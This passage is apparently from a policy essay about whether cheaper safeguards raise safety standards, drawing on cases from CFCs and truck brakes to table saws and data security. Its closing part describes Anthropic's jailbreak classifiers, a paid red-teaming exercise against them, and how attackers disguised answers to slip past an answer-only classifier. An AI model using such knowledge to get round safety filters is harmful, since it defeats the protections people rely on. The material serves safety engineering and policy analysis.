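In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research suggesting that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent application, and in 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. Californians got cleaner petrol, but the rule was more expensive than the regulator had been led to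 expect. The inventor of a safety brake for table saws also held patents on the brake while seeking a federal rule.

*For Safety or Profit?* (2019), which uses a formal model and a study of health and safety standards, also finds that companies sometimes seek stricter rules for their own products and get them by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Regulators should therefore be as careful with a company's evidence that a safeguard is cheap as with evidence that it is expensive.

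The most famous example is DuPont, and writers on the ozone negotiations disagree about its motives. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted broad regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs. Governments agreed to halve production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

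*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit was an important reason for the change. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. An American ban on most CFC aerosols had cost DuPont and other US producers an estimated 20% of the world market, while European producers carried on. Substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies would be able to make them. Customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs were available, but a treaty could create the market. The paper describes the resulting alliance with environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

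Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, rejects the more extreme claim that DuPont made a secret breakthrough before the treaty, in a reply published by Grist (2011). By his account, the big producers had all stopped research on alternatives by about 1980. In 1986 DuPont could only repeat its 1979 assessment that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take years to develop. The American producers had accepted something like a freeze and protested loudly when negotiators moved to a 50% cut. The important technical advances began in early 1988, after the treaty.

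Parson traces the story of the breakthrough to a 1993 paper, apparently co-written by Maxwell, that was based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. The 1997 article is more cautious, reporting that European producers suspected a breakthrough but that DuPont had made only limited progress.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because DuPont could expect to win the race to make a substitute without yet having one that worked. Falkner (2005) takes a similar position in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, where he argues that the companies' control over research gave them "technological power" to influence which restrictions governments thought were feasible. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and it revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty.

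Parson's chronology still matters more for the question of cost, because substitutes that nobody had yet made practical can't have persuaded governments to act in 1987. The theory of promotion fits DuPont better in 1991, when substitutes were on the way to market and its executives urged the EPA to phase out CFCs sooner.

### Settling for the cheap measure

A cheap safeguard can also make a better one harder to justify, as cheaper chemical injection did for the catalytic unit in the permit example. In the chatbot example, where the expected loss is $500,000 a year, suppose the only safeguard available stops 99% of incidents and costs $450,000. A regulator who compares costs with benefits would require it, because it averts $495,000 of harm. Then someone invents the filter, which stops 80% of incidents for $100,000. The stronger safeguard now averts only $95,000 more harm than the filter but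 costs $350,000 more. The regulator requires the filter instead, and the expected harm rises from $5,000 a year to $100,000.

If the estimates are right, this is a good decision, because safeguards and accidents together now cost $200,000 a year instead of $455,000. But if the true expected loss is more than about $1.8 million a year, the regulator should have kept the stronger safeguard. Estimates of the damage that advanced AI could do are uncertain by much more than that, so a standard based on the cheap measure could be badly wrong.

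DuPont, for example, later defended the cheaper measure. Some of the easiest replacements for CFCs were HCFCs, close chemical relatives that do less damage to the ozone layer. The 1987 treaty therefore left them out, and producers expanded their output even though scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common one might prove unacceptable. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. The company also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes.

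Congress passed limits on HCFCs in 1990, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one, and governments added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992. In 2016 they added HFCs, another group of replacements, because these warm the climate. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 15% of the original uses switched to HFCs or similar chemicals. The rest moved to different technologies, contained the chemicals better or disappeared. As a stopgap, HCFCs probably helped governments get rid of CFCs faster, and they didn't freeze the standard. But the treaty had expert panels and regular meetings to revise it, which many safety codes lack.

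Under American free-speech law, an available safeguard can make a legal mandate unconstitutional. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime, punishable by fines and prison, for commercial websites to post sexual material harmful to minors. A website could defend itself by showing that it had checked visitors' ages, for example with a credit card. Opponents argued that parents could protect children by installing filters.

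In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law blocked until a full trial. Because the law punished speech for its content, the government had to prove that less restrictive alternatives would be less effective, and it hadn't proved this for filters. The Court thought filters might well work better. They could block foreign websites, and one witness estimated that 40% of the material came from abroad. A commission set up by Congress had also rated two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, compared with 5.9 and 5.5 for two kinds of age check.

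This reasoning didn't depend on the filters' price or maturity. The trial court had no figures on how often filters blocked harmless pages or missed harmful ones, and the Court counted that gap against the government. Congress might be unable to require filters, but that mattered little because it could encourage parents to use them, so a voluntary safeguard was enough to delay a compulsory one.

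Twenty-one years later, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a less demanding test. Under that test a state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method, so challengers could no longer defeat such a law by arguing that other measures would protect children better. The Court chose this test mainly for legal reasons. States have long required proof of age for buying such material in person, and the majority held that adults have no right to avoid proving their age.

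Technology helped Texas at the next step. The majority called the permitted methods, government identification and transaction records, plainly legitimate, and noted that many pornographic websites and other industries already used them. This wide adoption made the mandate easier to defend, even though the methods weren't especially cheap. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) estimates that compliance could cost the industry tens of millions of dollars a year. An alternative to a mandate, by contrast, is a serious legal threat only when a court applies the stricter test. An AI developer challenging a law about what chatbots may say could point to filters that users can install themselves, but the argument might fail unless the court treated the law as a restriction on the content of protected speech.

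AI codes could also end up covering only what is easiest to measure. If a code covers only weapons filters, which are much easier to test than alignment, a company can comply without working on alignment, and then cite its compliance when someone proposes a stricter rule. This is mostly a prediction so far.

### Slowing only the careful companies

Everything so far in this section involves a regulator or a court. A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, considers what happens without one. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Its argument has four premises:

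1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI, because they attract more investment and their models help to build the next ones.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

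If all four hold, new safety research slows the cautious companies and the reckless ones pull ahead, and their lead helps them extend it further. The post concludes that strong research with weak policy could be worse than weak research with weak policy. It recommends spending more on lobbying and advocacy, even if the money has to come from research.

The author thinks the claim that caution slows a company down is perhaps the weakest of the four. Amodei gives it some support, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But the size of the effect depends on what the safeguards cost, and the author concedes that they might not slow careful companies much if research reduces the computing power that safety testing needs.

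If two companies each need 100 days to build a new generation of models, and safeguards add 10% to one company's time, that company will be 100 days, or a full generation, behind after ten generations. If safeguards add only 1%, it will be 10 days behind, a gap that luck or one good idea could close. (This ignores the advantage of being ahead, which would widen both gaps.) Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model and probably less to the time needed to build the next one. Long rounds of testing cause more delay, especially when a model fails and the company has to retrain it.

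The argument therefore works best against research showing that companies need to do more, and poorly against research that makes existing safeguards cheaper. The post is mostly about the first kind, since its bad scenario begins with researchers showing that additional safeguards are necessary. But it adds that investors might avoid careful companies even if safeguards cost little, for fear that their money is being wasted.

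Amodei disputes the idea that only careful companies will adopt safeguards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to follow. Rivals can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. Amodei also asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't show that those companies adopted the practice.

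The history of aerosol sprays gives some support to both sides. In 1975 the consumer-goods company SC Johnson announced and advertised that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. According to Andersen and colleagues, boycotts and local bans helped the switch along, and almost every American company had made it by the time federal agencies banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. That looks very much like a race to the top. But most European companies kept using CFCs and denied that alternatives were available, even though the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs after the ban. The alternatives were cheaper than CFCs, but the lower price wasn't enough to spread them to markets where the public and the government weren't asking for them.

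Publishing a safeguard also removes the profit motive that Puller describes for promoting it, because rivals can then meet a new rule just as cheaply. A company that publishes its methods and still asks for regulation must have another reason, such as preventing a less careful competitor from undercutting it.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works to some extent for any company but more powerfully for the leader, and he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. If expensive safeguards made a careful company fall behind, it would have less influence over its competitors just when they had the most reason to ignore it. Cheap safeguards make that less likely. But when safeguards are expensive, even someone who believes in leading by voluntary example has good reason to want legislation, as Amodei does.

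## Whether cost was what held past safety standards back

Most of the arguments so far assume that a cheaper safeguard affects the standard, though they disagree about how. A sceptic doubts that it has any effect, and thinks a standard usually stays low for reasons that a lower price doesn't change: nobody has proved that the safeguard works, no official has the legal power to require it, an organised industry opposes it, or nothing terrible has happened yet.

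Lifeboat rules suggest that cost was not what held safety standards back. The *Titanic* sailed in 1912 with about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. This was legal because the British rules, which dated from 1894, required no more boats on a ship of 46,000 tons than on one of 10,000. Extra boats would have cost very little compared with the ship, and everybody knew what they were for. Yet governments agreed to require places for everyone aboard only after about 1,500 people had died. More recently, American requirements for carbon capture changed with the president rather than with prices, and European companies kept using CFCs in their sprays even though the alternatives were cheaper.

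The best reply to the sceptic is that industry opposition and missing evidence both depend partly on cost. An industry will fight a $2,000 requirement harder than a $20 one, and companies are more likely to try a cheap device, which produces evidence about it. So finding either obstacle in a case doesn't show that cost was irrelevant. Timing is better evidence, because if cost was the obstacle, the standard should have risen soon after the price fell.

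### Anti-lock brakes on trucks

A truck that brakes too hard can lock its wheels and slide, and its trailer may swing round towards the cab. An anti-lock device briefly releases the brake when it senses that a wheel is about to lock. In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, required trucks to stop in such short distances that many needed much stronger brakes. It also prohibited the wheels from locking for more than a moment. In practice, manufacturers had to install anti-lock devices, which added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck. According to *Chaos in USA*, a 1976 trade report in Commercial Motor, the expense had held down sales.

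The rule took effect for trucks in March 1975, and many of the devices failed. The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) describes several spot checks. A haulage company found that 65% of the devices on its new trailers malfunctioned, General Motors found 59% out of action, and a later survey of trailers found 48% not working. The samples were small, but the problems were serious. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning, and Greyhound disconnected the devices on its new buses as soon as they arrived. A truck with a failed device could be more dangerous than an old truck without one, because its stronger front brakes could make it veer or jackknife.

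NHTSA had road-tested only three of the new tractor-trailers after the rule took effect, and more than a year later it still hadn't checked whether vehicles complied. The court held that the rule was "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". It suspended the anti-lock requirement until the agency had convincing evidence that the devices were reliable in use.

The manufacturers had also complained about the cost, but the judges recorded the figures in a footnote and decided the issue on reliability. They agreed that trucks needed better brakes and called the goals of the rule reasonable. The court would have rejected the requirement over the same failure rates even if the devices had been free, and would probably have upheld it at $1,500 if they had worked.

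After the decision, American manufacturers stopped developing anti-lock brakes for trucks. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) reports that one supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. The failed mandate had therefore destroyed much of the domestic market in which companies might have fixed the problem. Better evidence came from Europe, where hauliers were using newer devices and reporting one or two component failures a month per thousand vehicles. NHTSA then ran a two-year trial of 200 trucks, in which 19 components failed. Congress told the agency in 1991 to start work on a new braking rule, and in 1995 NHTSA required anti-lock brakes again, starting with truck tractors built from March 1997.

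The devices had also become cheaper. The 1975 price was equivalent to roughly $3,400 to $4,200 in 1995 dollars, and NHTSA's final estimate in 1995 was $857 per tractor. But the agency reached that figure only after proposing the rule, by taking apart three manufacturers' systems to see what they cost to make. When it proposed the rule, it estimated a cost of about $2,900, not far below the old price. NHTSA was ready to go ahead at that price because it had evidence that the devices worked.

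This is the sceptic's best case, and it should worry anyone who wants to require AI safeguards early. A rule that comes before the evidence can fail in court and set the safeguard back by years. Here the new requirement came nineteen years after the court's decision, and foreign companies had to supply much of the evidence.

### Backup cameras

In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old boy who died when his father accidentally reversed over him. It required NHTSA to write a rule letting drivers see the area behind their cars. The agency had until February 2011, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*, but it didn't issue the final rule until 2014.

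Congress had ordered the rule and NHTSA's research favoured cameras, so neither a lack of legal authority nor a lack of proof explains that delay. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) estimates that cameras prevent 28–33% of the crashes in which a reversing vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Parking sensors were cheaper, but in tests drivers generally ignored the warning or paused briefly and kept reversing. Extra mirrors gave a view that was too small and distorted. NHTSA rejected both, so cheap alternatives did not weaken the standard, though they might have if nobody had tested them on real drivers.

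Cost is a much better explanation for the delay of the camera rule. When NHTSA proposed the rule in 2010, it estimated a camera would add $58 to $203 to the price of a vehicle. It then postponed the final version four times, and Automotive News (2014) reported that the law's supporters in Congress blamed White House resistance to the proposal. The industry expected to pay $2.7 billion a year, according to Automotive Fleet. In 2013, NHTSA said it needed more data on costs and benefits.

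By 2014 NHTSA's estimate of a camera's cost had dropped to $43–45 for a vehicle that already had a suitable screen and $132–142 for one that didn't. Even at those prices the cameras failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the lower price alone doesn't seem to explain why the agency acted. NHTSA put the rule's annual cost at $546–620 million and its annual benefits at $265–396 million. The price would have had to fall by roughly another 30–50% for the two to match. NHTSA did argue that the figures left out some of the harm, such as the grief of parents who had hit their own child. But it also said that the law required it to act and that nothing cheaper would comply. Safety groups had sued in September 2013 to force a decision.

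Lower prices probably also helped indirectly, by encouraging automakers to install cameras voluntarily. Drivers liked cameras, and more cars had navigation screens that could display the picture. Automotive Fleet cites an estimate that 46% of 2014 models had a camera as standard. NHTSA expected the share to reach 73% by 2018, leaving only 27% of new vehicles for the rule to change. Even at the original price per car, equipping 27% of vehicles instead of all of them would have cut the total cost from $2.7 billion to about $730 million. So most of the fall in the total cost came from voluntary adoption, and cheaper equipment accounted for the rest.

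Voluntary adoption doesn't improve the ratio of benefits to costs, since every car that already has a camera is excluded from both. But it leaves fewer companies with a reason to object. Something similar may have happened with the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, if most tugs already carried them. It is hard to say how much of the camera adoption was voluntary, because carmakers knew from 2008 that a rule was coming. NHTSA couldn't separate voluntary adoption from preparation for the rule either, and its lower estimate of adoption without a rule was 59%.

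### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In early 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that these systems reduced rear-end crashes by about 40%. That March, twenty carmakers with 99% of the American market promised to make them standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. NHTSA, which had helped negotiate the pledge, said it would achieve this three years faster than regulation. Consumer groups petitioned for a binding rule anyway, and the agency rejected the petition, partly because of the pledge.

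All twenty companies had kept the pledge by the end of 2023. A proven and fairly cheap safeguard had become nearly universal without any law requiring it, which supports the idea that low cost helps safety measures spread. But the pledge was undemanding, since its test involved no pedestrians and speeds of no more than 25 miles an hour. For several years it also gave NHTSA a reason not to write stricter rules, and critics of industry codes worry that they stall regulation in this way.

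Congress ended that in November 2021 by ordering a rule, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes it in detail. From September 2029, a new car must be able to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and must detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. It estimated the cost at about $23 per vehicle, or $354 million a year.

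On those figures, the braking rule costs about $1 million for each death it prevents, without counting the injuries. The camera rule cost between $15.9 million and $26.3 million for each "equivalent life" saved, a measure that does include injuries. The braking rule still met opposition, though it should have met much less than the camera rule if cost decided which standards survive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, got only minor changes, and petitioned a federal court to review it in January 2025. The new administration then asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. In March 2026 the administration said it was preparing to propose giving manufacturers two more years to comply. As of April 2026 the case was still on hold and the 2029 deadline still stood.

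The carmakers would reject the $23 figure. They say the rule will make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers, presumably by making cars brake unnecessarily. NHTSA assumed in its estimate that most cars need little more than better software. If the sensors in current cars can't do what the rule requires, the cost is considerably higher. So the dispute is partly about whether the technology can meet the 62-mile-an-hour test, and the government has conceded that parts of the standard are "challenging".

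A safeguard can be cheap and mature at one level of performance but expensive and immature at the next. This is likely true of a chatbot filter that stops casual misuse but not a determined expert. A developer's low cost figure for stopping casual misuse is weak evidence of what a regulator could demand for stopping experts.

### Table saws

Table saws are the case where cost did the most to hold back a standard. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a system that puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal and triggers a brake, which stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second and pulls it below the table. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. After the large toolmakers declined to license the system, Gass started a company, SawStop, which petitioned for a federal rule in 2003 and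 began selling saws in 2004.

In 2005 Carlos Osorio, who was installing wooden floors near Boston, badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that cost less than $200 and had no such brake. He sued the manufacturer for selling a defective design, and Gass testified as an expert. The company argued that the brake would make a light, cheap saw heavier and much more expensive, and that a ruling for Osorio would in effect ban the whole category. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010, although it found him 35% at fault. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). Under Massachusetts law, cost and weight were among the factors for the jury to consider, and a large increase in price didn't automatically defeat the claim.

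*Osorio* shows that a jury may expect a safeguard that is neither cheap nor customary, as long as somebody has demonstrated it. But the verdict bound only the parties. In a similar case in Illinois, a jury found for Ryobi, and in 2013 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of errors in the first. A toolmaker could reasonably decide that paying for an occasional lost lawsuit was cheaper than redesigning its saws, and the main manufacturers kept selling saws without the brake.

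That left the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household products. According to CPSC (2025), the agency started work on a rule in October 2011, the same month as the *Osorio* decision, proposed one in May 2017, and issued a revised proposal in 2023. The estimates favored a rule. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* cites an estimate of 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion. The commission's staff calculated in 2023 that the benefits of a rule would exceed its costs by over $1 billion a year.

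The toolmakers replied in the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the price of saws would more than double, that some manufacturers would leave the market, and that their own voluntary standards were enough. The price claim is plausible for the cheapest models. By the early 2020s, SawStop's least expensive saw cost about $900, while a basic saw from another brand cost a few hundred dollars.

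Part of that difference was due to patents. Bosch began selling a saw with a different skin-sensing system in 2015, but SawStop sued, and in 2017 a federal trade agency blocked imports of the Bosch saw for infringing its patents. SawStop, which was asking for the mandate, therefore controlled much of what the mandate would cost its rivals. In 2024 its new owner promised to give up an important patent if a rule took effect. Many of the older patents had expired by then, but the toolmakers thought enough remained to cause trouble. In CPSC (2023), Commissioner Peter Feldman asks staff about new government guidance on how regulations affect competition.

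Feldman was acting chairman by August 2025, when the commission announced it was dropping the proposal. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* describes the background, a fight over the removal of commissioners that went to the Supreme Court. In CPSC's announcement, Feldman said rules that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition" were no longer a priority. The commission formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, 26 years after the invention.

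The rule passed the agency's own cost-benefit test and fell because the agency's leadership changed, but that doesn't explain why the toolmakers resisted for more than twenty years. They would have had little reason to fight if the brake had added $20 to a saw and anyone could have made it. In this case a much lower price probably would have produced a standard. It is less clear that better engineering could have lowered the price that far, since a rival with a cheaper design could still lose a patent suit, as Bosch did.

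### Low-cost defences against hackers

Data security is the closest precedent from software. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices, which its statute has defined since 1994 with a test close to the Hand formula. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the injury must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The money a company saves by leaving out a defence counts as a benefit, because customers may pay lower prices.

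From 2005 the FTC used this power against companies with poor security, and its complaints explicitly cited the low cost of the defences they lacked. In 2006, after a breach at the payment processor CardSystems exposed tens of millions of cards, the FTC accused the company of omitting simple, low-cost and "readily available" defences against a common type of attack. No regulation had listed those defences. By early 2014 the agency had settled fifty data-security cases, and the companies typically agreed to run a security programme and submit to audits for many years.

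Nearly every company settled, so no appeals court had ruled on whether the FTC had authority over cybersecurity until the hotel group Wyndham challenged it. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card numbers unencrypted, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to put firewalls at critical points. Wyndham argued that the unfairness law didn't cover cybersecurity and that the agency had never told companies what it expected of them.

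In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments. It reasoned that companies could tell from the statute itself that they had to compare the probability and expected size of the harm with the cost of stronger security. A company might be unsure of the result in a close case, the court said, but this one wasn't close, particularly after the second attack. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and Wyndham settled that December without a trial.

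This is the closest thing in the five cases to a standard that rises automatically as a safeguard gets cheaper. But the flexible test worked much less well for telling companies what to install beforehand than for accusing a company after a breach. This became clear in 2018, when another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to do.

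The FTC moved towards written requirements in 2021, when it amended its Safeguards Rule, which covers non-bank financial companies, including mortgage brokers and many car dealers. Since June 2023, these companies have had to encrypt customers' information and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can use an equivalent measure if the person in charge of its security approves it in writing.

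These safeguards had long been affordable. Google released a free app for multi-factor authentication in 2010, so at least that part of the price had been close to zero for more than a decade before the rule took effect. The main changes in between were legal and political. *Wyndham* confirmed the FTC's general authority, and *LabMD* made vague orders risky. In 2017, New York wrote its own detailed rule for financial companies, and a breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of about 147 million people. The low price still mattered, because the FTC could cite it when companies objected to the expense. But it didn't determine when the FTC imposed the requirement, and most companies outside finance still have no comparable federal rule.

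### A test across 39 countries

Individual cases can't show how often cheaper technology leads to regulation. The best statistical evidence comes from coal-fired power plants, which emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. *Trade, Technology, and the Environment* (Lovely and Popp, 2008) reports that countries which regulated these gases after 1980 generally did so at much lower incomes than earlier adopters. Most countries that limited sulphur dioxide before 1980 had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 a head in 1995 dollars, and later adopters were progressively poorer.

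Lovely and Popp suspected that technology was the reason, since the pioneers had to develop the equipment and later countries could buy it from abroad. In their model, a government weighs its citizens' welfare against contributions from a coal lobby, and chooses a stricter standard as pollution control gets cheaper. This captures the reply to the sceptic quite well, because the lobby's opposition is a real obstacle in the model but shrinks as complying gets cheaper.

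To test the idea, they recorded the year in which each country first regulated each gas, and followed 39 countries from 1980 to 2000. They measured technology by counting American patents on pollution controls, keeping only inventions that someone had also patented abroad, since these are usually the valuable ones. They combined the counts into a "knowledge stock" for each year t:

K(t) = Σ e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) × PAT(t−s)

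Here PAT(t−s) is the number of patents from s years earlier, and the sum runs over all past years. The first factor gives old inventions less weight as they become obsolete. The second gives very new ones less weight because knowledge takes time to spread. A patent's weight is 0.22 in its first year, peaks at about 0.48 after four years, and falls to 0.13 after twenty. Lovely and Popp set the stock for 1980 at 100, and the stock for sulphur dioxide eventually reached about 240.

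They then estimated a hazard regression, a method that medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the chance that a country which hasn't yet regulated will do so in a given year. It is written as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX),

where h₀ is a baseline that changes over time in the same way for every country, X stands for characteristics such as income and coal production, and β measures their effects.

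The knowledge stock is the same for all countries in any year, so Lovely and Popp couldn't measure its effect directly by comparing countries. They instead tested whether growing knowledge mattered more in countries that were open to trade and could easily import the equipment, and found that it did. With the stock at its 1980 level, one extra percentage point of imports relative to national income raised the chance of regulating sulphur dioxide by about 17% through better access to technology. But it also lowered the chance by about 30%, because companies that compete with imports can't easily pass the cost on to customers. The net effect was a fall of about 18%. With the stock at 240, the net effect was a rise of about 3%. The net effect became positive in the early 1990s, and most of the low-income countries that regulated sulphur dioxide did so after that.

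Other factors mattered at least as much. A rise in income equal to 10% of the average increased a country's chance of regulating by about 36%. Countries that mined a lot of coal were less likely to act, and no country introduced sulphur limits in a year when it elected its chief executive. For basic nitrogen oxide rules, which plants could meet with inexpensive changes to their boilers, the effect of access to technology was about a third as large. For strict rules, which required costly equipment, the effect disappeared. Most countries that adopted the strict rules were rich enough to develop the equipment themselves, and several in Eastern Europe adopted them because they wanted to join the European Union.

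The study supports the claim that available technology leads countries to regulate earlier, but the evidence has limits. Because the knowledge stock rises over time everywhere, its overall effect can't be separated from other changes in the same period, such as growing public concern about acid rain or regulation by neighbouring countries. The sulphur results come from about two dozen countries' decisions, and the import figures above are only weakly significant, although a second measure of openness gave stronger results. Lovely and Popp also recorded when a country first regulated, which is weak evidence of how strict its rule was.

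The most important limit is that patents don't measure prices. A larger patent stock could mean that equipment had become cheaper, more reliable or easier to buy, and the regression can't separate these. Popp's own summary for the magazine Resources reasonably emphasises falling costs, but the truck brakes show how different cost and reliability can be.

The results also link this position to technology forcing. Much of the knowledge existed because the pioneers had regulated first. Patents on nitrogen oxide controls, for example, increased after Germany and Japan passed strict limits in the 1980s, and catalytic converters had reached mass production under American rules. A country or state that pays the high early costs can make it easier for others to follow, even those that would never have gone first.

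### The cases side by side

Several causes overlapped in most of these cases, so the last column is a judgment about which mattered most.

| Safeguard | Cost | Shown to work | Required | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck anti-lock brakes | $1,200–1,500 per truck in 1975, about $857 per tractor in 1995 | Late 1980s in Europe, about 1991 in the US | 1975, suspended in 1978, again from 1997 | Unreliable devices |
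| Backup cameras | $58–203 per vehicle in 2010, $43–142 in 2014 | About 2010 | 2014 rule, all new vehicles by 2018 | Cost |
| Automatic emergency braking | About $23 extra per vehicle for the 2024 rule, which carmakers dispute | About 2016 at low speeds, disputed at 62 mph | 2024 rule, due in 2029 | Reliance on the pledge, then industry opposition and doubts about performance |
| Table saw brakes | Could more than double the price of a cheap saw | On sale from 2004 | Never, proposal dropped in 2025 | Cost, patents and a change of leadership |
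| Encryption and multi-factor login | Low, with free login apps from 2010 | Before 2010 | 2021 rule for financial companies, in force from 2023 | Unsettled legal authority and no written rule |
| Sulphur controls on coal plants | Not measured directly | 1970s | From the 1970s in the pioneers, mostly later elsewhere | Low income, coal interests and access to technology |

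## How cheap and how well proven AI safeguards are now

A developer can now guard a large chatbot against people seeking help with weapons by using about 1% more computation, and there is fairly good evidence that the guard works. The evidence is much weaker for safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Price is not the main problem with those safeguards, just as it wasn't with the truck brakes of 1975.

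### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. Under its chemical weapons rules, a model may explain school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers, rewords and translates them, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

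In the January 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway. Both classifiers were language models and ran on every exchange, which explains the 23.7% overhead.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports tests of two different versions of the safeguard. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a reliable way around it. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The cost figures come from a later version, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks. That version refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. So in early 2025 no single version had both a long record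 against human attackers and a tolerable cost, and citing the two results together as proof of a practical safeguard would have overstated the evidence.

### Why the classifiers became cheaper

Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore began by replacing the old pair of classifiers with a single one that judges the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more computation, but testers found serious failures at about half the rate.

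The savings came from running this full classifier less often. Suppose it costs 1 unit to run on an exchange. If a cheaper check costs a units and passes on a fraction f of exchanges to the full classifier, the average cost per exchange is

a + f.

The first low-compute check was a language model about a third of the size of the full check, and it passed about 10% of exchanges on to the full check. Average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the full check uses. The smaller model accounted for three quarters of that, so the next step was to reduce its compute to almost nothing.

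As a language model works out what to write next, it turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about what the text means. A linear probe reuses numbers the model has already calculated, multiplying each by a learned weight and adding up the results to score how dangerous the exchange looks. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of one), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With *a* close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was with the first lightweight check.

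The probe can be oversensitive because the system checks a flagged exchange again instead of refusing it. The system then combines the probe's score with the full classifier's. In tests, the combination performed better than either one alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

A newer base model and more efficient software also cut the cost of the full classifier to about a third of what it had been, a bigger saving than the first cheap check brought. Developers may get more savings like this as their models improve, even if nobody works on the safeguard itself.

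### How large the improvement is

The figures for the four designs show each one's cost relative to that of the previous classifiers, not to the cost of running Claude.

| Design | Computation, previous classifiers = 100 | Serious failures per million attack attempts | Refusals per million real requests |
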